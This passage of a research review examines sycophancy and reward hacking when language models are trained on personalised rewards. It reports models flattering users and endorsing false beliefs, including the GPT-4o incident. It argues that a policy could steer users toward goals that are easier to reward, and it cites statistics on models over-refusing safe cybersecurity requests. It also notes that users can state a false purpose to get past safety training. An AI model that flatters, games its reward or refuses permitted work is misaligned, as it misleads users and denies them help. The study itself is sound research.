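Profiles also reveal what users believe, so a policy can agree with them. Agreement is often the right response, so counting how often a model agrees is a poor measure of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study from Meta, therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where a model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

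Their grader is a language model that first considers whether the user's claim is valid, refuted, contested or impossible to verify, among other options. It then rates the response's agreeability from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human labels on 92% of 299 examples, and matched experts' agreed labels on 93% of another 99.

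The researchers used the grader to test a common explanation of sycophancy, that annotators prefer responses that agree with the user. They used it to compare the preferred and rejected responses in each pair from three datasets of human preferences.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
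| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The preference for agreement is modest, and part of it is legitimate. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. The datasets differed much more on moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, where the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Community Alignment was designed to study diverse values and used annotators from five countries, whereas Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so both the annotators and their task differed.

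Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these datasets. They point out that even the legitimate part of the gap could do harm, because a reward model trained mostly on valid claims may learn that agreement is good in general.

### Rubrics that reward agreement

Next, they tested whether rubrics can teach a policy to agree with users. From a list of 3,602 values that AI models express in conversation, they picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote two rubrics for each value, one that emphasised it and one that emphasised its opposite. The instructions to Claude didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics required it. The one that emphasised social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

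The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on each of the 40 rubrics for 1,000 steps, then tested the policies on SycoDrift, their own set of about 3,300 messages that press for agreement. Policies trained on rubrics that emphasised a value agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for rubrics that suppressed it. A neutral rubric gave 37.89%, so roughly two-thirds of the 2.95-point difference came from emphasising the value and one-third from suppressing it.

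The effect was small, but all 20 pairs differed in the expected direction. The largest difference was 5.98 points, for supportiveness. The average difference grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500. But the researchers chose the values because they expected an effect. When they tried 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that a rubric for an admirable value can reward agreement by accident, but not how often this happens in practice.

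A user who asks for a supportive chatbot could run into the same problem. They might want patience and a kind tone, but a language model that translates the request into criteria could add one against challenging their views. The policy would then meet every criterion while failing to tell the user something they needed to know. As in the previous section, the criteria omit a quality the user needs, but here they also discourage it.

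### User profiles in finished models

In the third experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no models. They put different kinds of text before each SycoDrift message and gave the result to 14 finished models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama. Each message had been written to draw agreement from a particular fictional person, so the researchers could compare that person's profile with someone else's.

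| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The person's profile | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A long conversation with a fictional person, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Someone else's profile | Little change |
| A long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

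Neither length nor an irrelevant profile had much effect, so the profile matters because of what it reveals about the person. It raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Conversation histories had a smaller effect, which appeared even when the history came from a different fictional person. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that remember past conversations, found a related change in style, with more deferential and agreeable wording when memory was switched on.

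The 6.97 points measure how finished models react to a profile in their input. No reward was involved, so the result isn't an example of reward hacking. But it suggests a risk for training, because the judge that supplies a personalised reward is usually a language model too. If reading a profile makes a judge more lenient towards answers that flatter the user's beliefs, the policy will learn to give such answers. The experiment didn't test whether profiles affect judges this way. It was a stress test, with complete profiles and messages written to provoke agreement, so the figures don't estimate how often ordinary users get sycophantic answers.

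### Sycophancy from pooled approval

A policy can learn sycophancy without a user profile, because people often state their beliefs in the prompt. Suppose someone asks who the president of South Africa is and adds that they are fairly sure it is still Jacob Zuma. Even a pooled reward model receives this belief as input and can reward a response that confirms it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on such a reward makes a policy more sycophantic. Consider only the responses that either endorse the false belief or correct it. By the exact solution for the policy, training changes the odds between them to

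$$\frac{\pi(\text{agree})}{\pi(\text{correct})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{agree})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct})} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\tau} \mid \text{agree}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\tau} \mid \text{correct}\big]}$$

where the averages are over the starting model's responses. Suppose the starting model confirms that Zuma is president 20% of the time, and every confirming response scores one point higher than every correction. With $\tau = 1$, the trained policy confirms it 40% of the time. With $\tau = 0.25$, it does so 93% of the time. A starting model that never confirms the belief would not begin to do so, however large the gap in reward.

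Training can increase agreement with the user even when corrections score higher on average. Suppose all corrections score 0, while nine in ten confirming responses score −1 and the tenth is charming enough to score 3. Confirming responses then average −0.6. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, with $\tau = 10$, lowers agreement slightly, to 19%. A weaker penalty, with $\tau = 1$, raises it to 37%, because training concentrates on the few responses with very high scores.

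The gap in reward comes from the annotators. If their choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, agreeable responses get the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeable response over the correction are positive. Annotators can therefore choose the agreeable response in most comparisons while corrections still get the higher average reward. For example, if they choose the agreeable response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative.

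Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since that person may share the misconception. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is consistent with this, although that dataset differs from the others in several ways.

To see how common the problem is, they used factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Optimisation therefore amplifies whichever tendency the reward already has, which on most questions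 was to score corrections higher.

They also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty from responses that endorse a false belief,

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \tau \ln \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\tau} \mid \text{agree}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\tau} \mid \text{correct}\big]}\right\}$$

In the first Zuma example, the penalty is 1 point, which cancels the advantage of agreeing and returns the policy to 20%. This removes the increase in sycophancy but not the sycophancy the starting model already had. Shapira and colleagues proved that the penalty works but did not train a policy with it. A developer would also need a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

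The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product came from user approval that wasn't personalised. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

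The usual tests did not catch the sycophancy. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

This history fits the mechanism, since people were rating answers to their own messages. It can't isolate the cause, because the update combined several changes, including some to ChatGPT's memory of its users. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It also promised users more control over the model's personality, saying that one default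 can't suit 500 million weekly users. OpenAI was thus offering personalisation as part of its answer to a failure of pooled approval.

Whether sycophancy counts as reward hacking again depends on whether the goal is to please users or to inform them. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat sycophancy, like excessive length, as hacking through surface features. Shapira and colleagues see it as part of the preferences themselves, which the reward model may have learned correctly.

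### Users who state a false purpose

A reward that depends on stated intent also gives users a reason to lie about it. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. They could be planning a celebration, doing a school project or building explosives. If the policy has learned to answer fully whenever the stated purpose is harmless, someone building explosives can get a full answer by claiming to be planning a celebration or doing a school project.

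Here the user exploits the policy, much as annotators can misreport their preferences to influence a pooled reward. The policy did not game the reward. The weakness can come from training data like the dataset with reversed preferences, where the written context determines which response is correct. Because the context in such data is never false, the reward model has no examples from which to learn that contexts can be false.

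Even a small share of liars can make it a bad policy to trust users' stated purposes. Suppose a detailed answer does 1 point of good when the user is honest and 100 points of harm when the user is dishonest. Giving it to everyone who states a harmless purpose does more good than harm only if fewer than one in 101 of them is lying. A student would gain nothing and harm nobody by lying about the purpose of the pizza essay, so the reward model can take the student's word for it.

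Tests on finished models suggest that stating an unverified purpose can change what users get. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) added claims to cybersecurity requests, such as that the user was working on a lab assignment. Three of five models hardly changed, one became more cautious, and one went from correctly refusing 54.5% of risky requests to as little as 20.8%. Nearly all refusals by the closed models in the study came from providers' filters, so the result may reflect those filters more than what the models learned from rewards.

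*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models adjust their help to the apparent intent behind a request. When a request was ambiguous, the models answered all five wordings safely only 53% of the time. In another 25% of cases, they answered some wordings safely and others unsafely. If rewording an honest request can change the outcome, someone willing to lie can try many versions to find one that works. But neither study used deliberately deceptive users or tested a reward model, so the claim that intent-conditioned rewards make lying more effective is still an argument rather than a finding.

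### Steering users towards easier goals

A policy could also raise its reward by changing what the user wants. Suppose it averages 0.9 on nutrition essays and 0.6 on business essays because it writes better about nutrition. The business student hasn't settled on an angle and asks for advice. If the policy persuades the student to write about nutrition, and the reward model grades the essay against this new goal, the policy earns 0.3 more on average without getting better at writing either kind of essay. The student may even be satisfied, because they have never seen a good business essay.

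The policy can game the reward this way only if it can influence the goal before the reward model applies it. That is impossible when the rubric is written before the policy responds, as in most of the rubric experiments described earlier. It becomes possible when training rewards whole conversations, or when a system updates a user's profile from choices that the policy's answers have shaped. A weaker version of the problem exists when the reward model infers the intent after reading the responses, as DeepSeek-GRM does when it writes its own principles. A persuasive response could then influence the standard used to judge it.

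The closest evidence covers only part of this argument about incentives. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how many useful options a model includes in its answers. For GPT-5.4-mini, the score fell from 86.5 without personal information to 46.9 with a profile, and to 39.1 with a profile and past conversations. If users choose from a narrower set of options and the system learns from those choices, their profiles could become narrower too. The measurements show only that a finished model offered fewer useful options, not that users' goals changed or that a policy learned to change them for reward.

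*One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes a way to learn personal reward models from little data, warns that a reward learned only from one person's past feedback may exaggerate their preferences, and that a small amount of data makes such a reward easier to hack. It does not test either warning with an experiment.

An obvious safeguard is to record the user's goal before the policy responds and grade the whole conversation against it, but this would also penalise good advice. A student working on a food product should change topic if the competition excludes food products, yet a policy that told them so would lose reward under the original goal. Letting the user confirm a new goal would help, but a persuasive policy could also talk the user into confirming it.

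### What should intent be allowed to change?

One proposal is to judge taste and format by the user's stated intent, but grade facts and safety by the same standard for everyone. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) defends a version of this called bounded personalisation, in which universal safety constraints limit how far a model adapts. *One Adapts to Any* likewise suggests combining personal rewards with a shared safety model.

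There is some direct evidence that personal reward models need such a limit. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) took a reward model that was good at judging safety and reasoning, and fine-tuned it on individual users' preferences. On two of three datasets, it became better at predicting those preferences but considerably worse at judging safety and reasoning. On the third, where users differed little, neither ability changed much. The losses came from the fine-tuning itself, as no policy was being trained against the model.

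A developer could implement the limit as a gate:

$$r(x,z,y) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{taste}}(x,z,y) & \text{if } y \text{ passes the fact and safety checks} \\ r_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Only the taste score depends on the intent $z$. A response that fails a check gets $r_{\min}$, which is lower than any taste score, so a bonus for style cannot make up for a false claim, whereas in a weighted sum it can. But this gate penalizes a trivial error in a long answer as much as a dangerous falsehood. If every response in a GRPO group fails a check, they all get $r_{\min}$ and the policy learns nothing from that group.

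The gate would do little about the note that lists a user's traits, because the note is accurate and harmless. It wouldn't prevent steering either, since the nutrition essay that the business student was talked into could pass both checks. Fixing these problems requires a better taste score and a goal that the policy can't influence.

Facts are also harder to separate from the user than the proposal suggests. Whether coffee is good for someone depends on whether they have hypertension, not on whether they believe it's harmless. The correct answer therefore differs between people, even though the standard of correctness is the same. A profile may contain both the condition and the belief, and hiding the whole profile from the fact checker would remove both. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots with long-term memory, avoids this difficulty by defining sycophancy only for questions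 whose answers shouldn't depend on the user's beliefs or attributes. A training system would have to decide, for each question, which profile entries the fact checker should see.

Some requests call for false or one-sided statements. A novelist may want a story in which Zuma is still president, and the pizza essay is supposed to argue a case. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's guidelines as setting bounds on what models may do, along with defaults for honesty, factuality, personality and style. Treating accuracy as a default that users can override makes sense for fiction, where nobody takes the story as a claim about the real president. It becomes risky if users can also override accuracy by saying they prefer agreement. The fact check should therefore apply to what a response presents as true.

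Moral and personal questions fall between fact and taste. When someone describes a quarrel and asks whether they were in the right, there is often no answer key, but the question isn't purely a matter of taste. Voters in Chatbot Arena also most clearly preferred validation of invalid claims on these questions. If the developer treats them as taste, the reward can favour flattery, but treating them as fact holds everyone to the judge's moral views, including people from communities that would see the quarrel differently.

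The argument for a common safety standard is that intent is hard to verify. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that training a model to comply or refuse according to the user's intent is brittle when that intent is hidden. The alternative they developed at OpenAI grades the safety of the response itself, so stating a false purpose doesn't raise the grade unless it makes the response safer. Safety also depended on the form of the answer in tests by Uppaal and colleagues, where 58% of high-level answers to ambiguous requests were unsafe, compared with 19% of answers that first turned the request into a safer task.

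This protection also harms honest users. Saebo and colleagues found five models that refused every high-risk cybersecurity request but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. A security engineer who truthfully explained their job would have been no better off. A verified employer account, or other evidence that is harder to fake than a sentence in the prompt, could justify different treatment, but the reward would then depend on something other than stated intent.

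A safety standard shared by all users can also reimpose the majority's taste. People disagree about which posts are offensive, and a check fitted to the majority's labels could forbid slang or frank talk about sex that a minority considers normal. A broader definition of harm leaves fewer cases where a user's stated intent can affect the reward. If the check covered only serious harms, such as help with weapons, the taste score would still reflect the minority's preferences.
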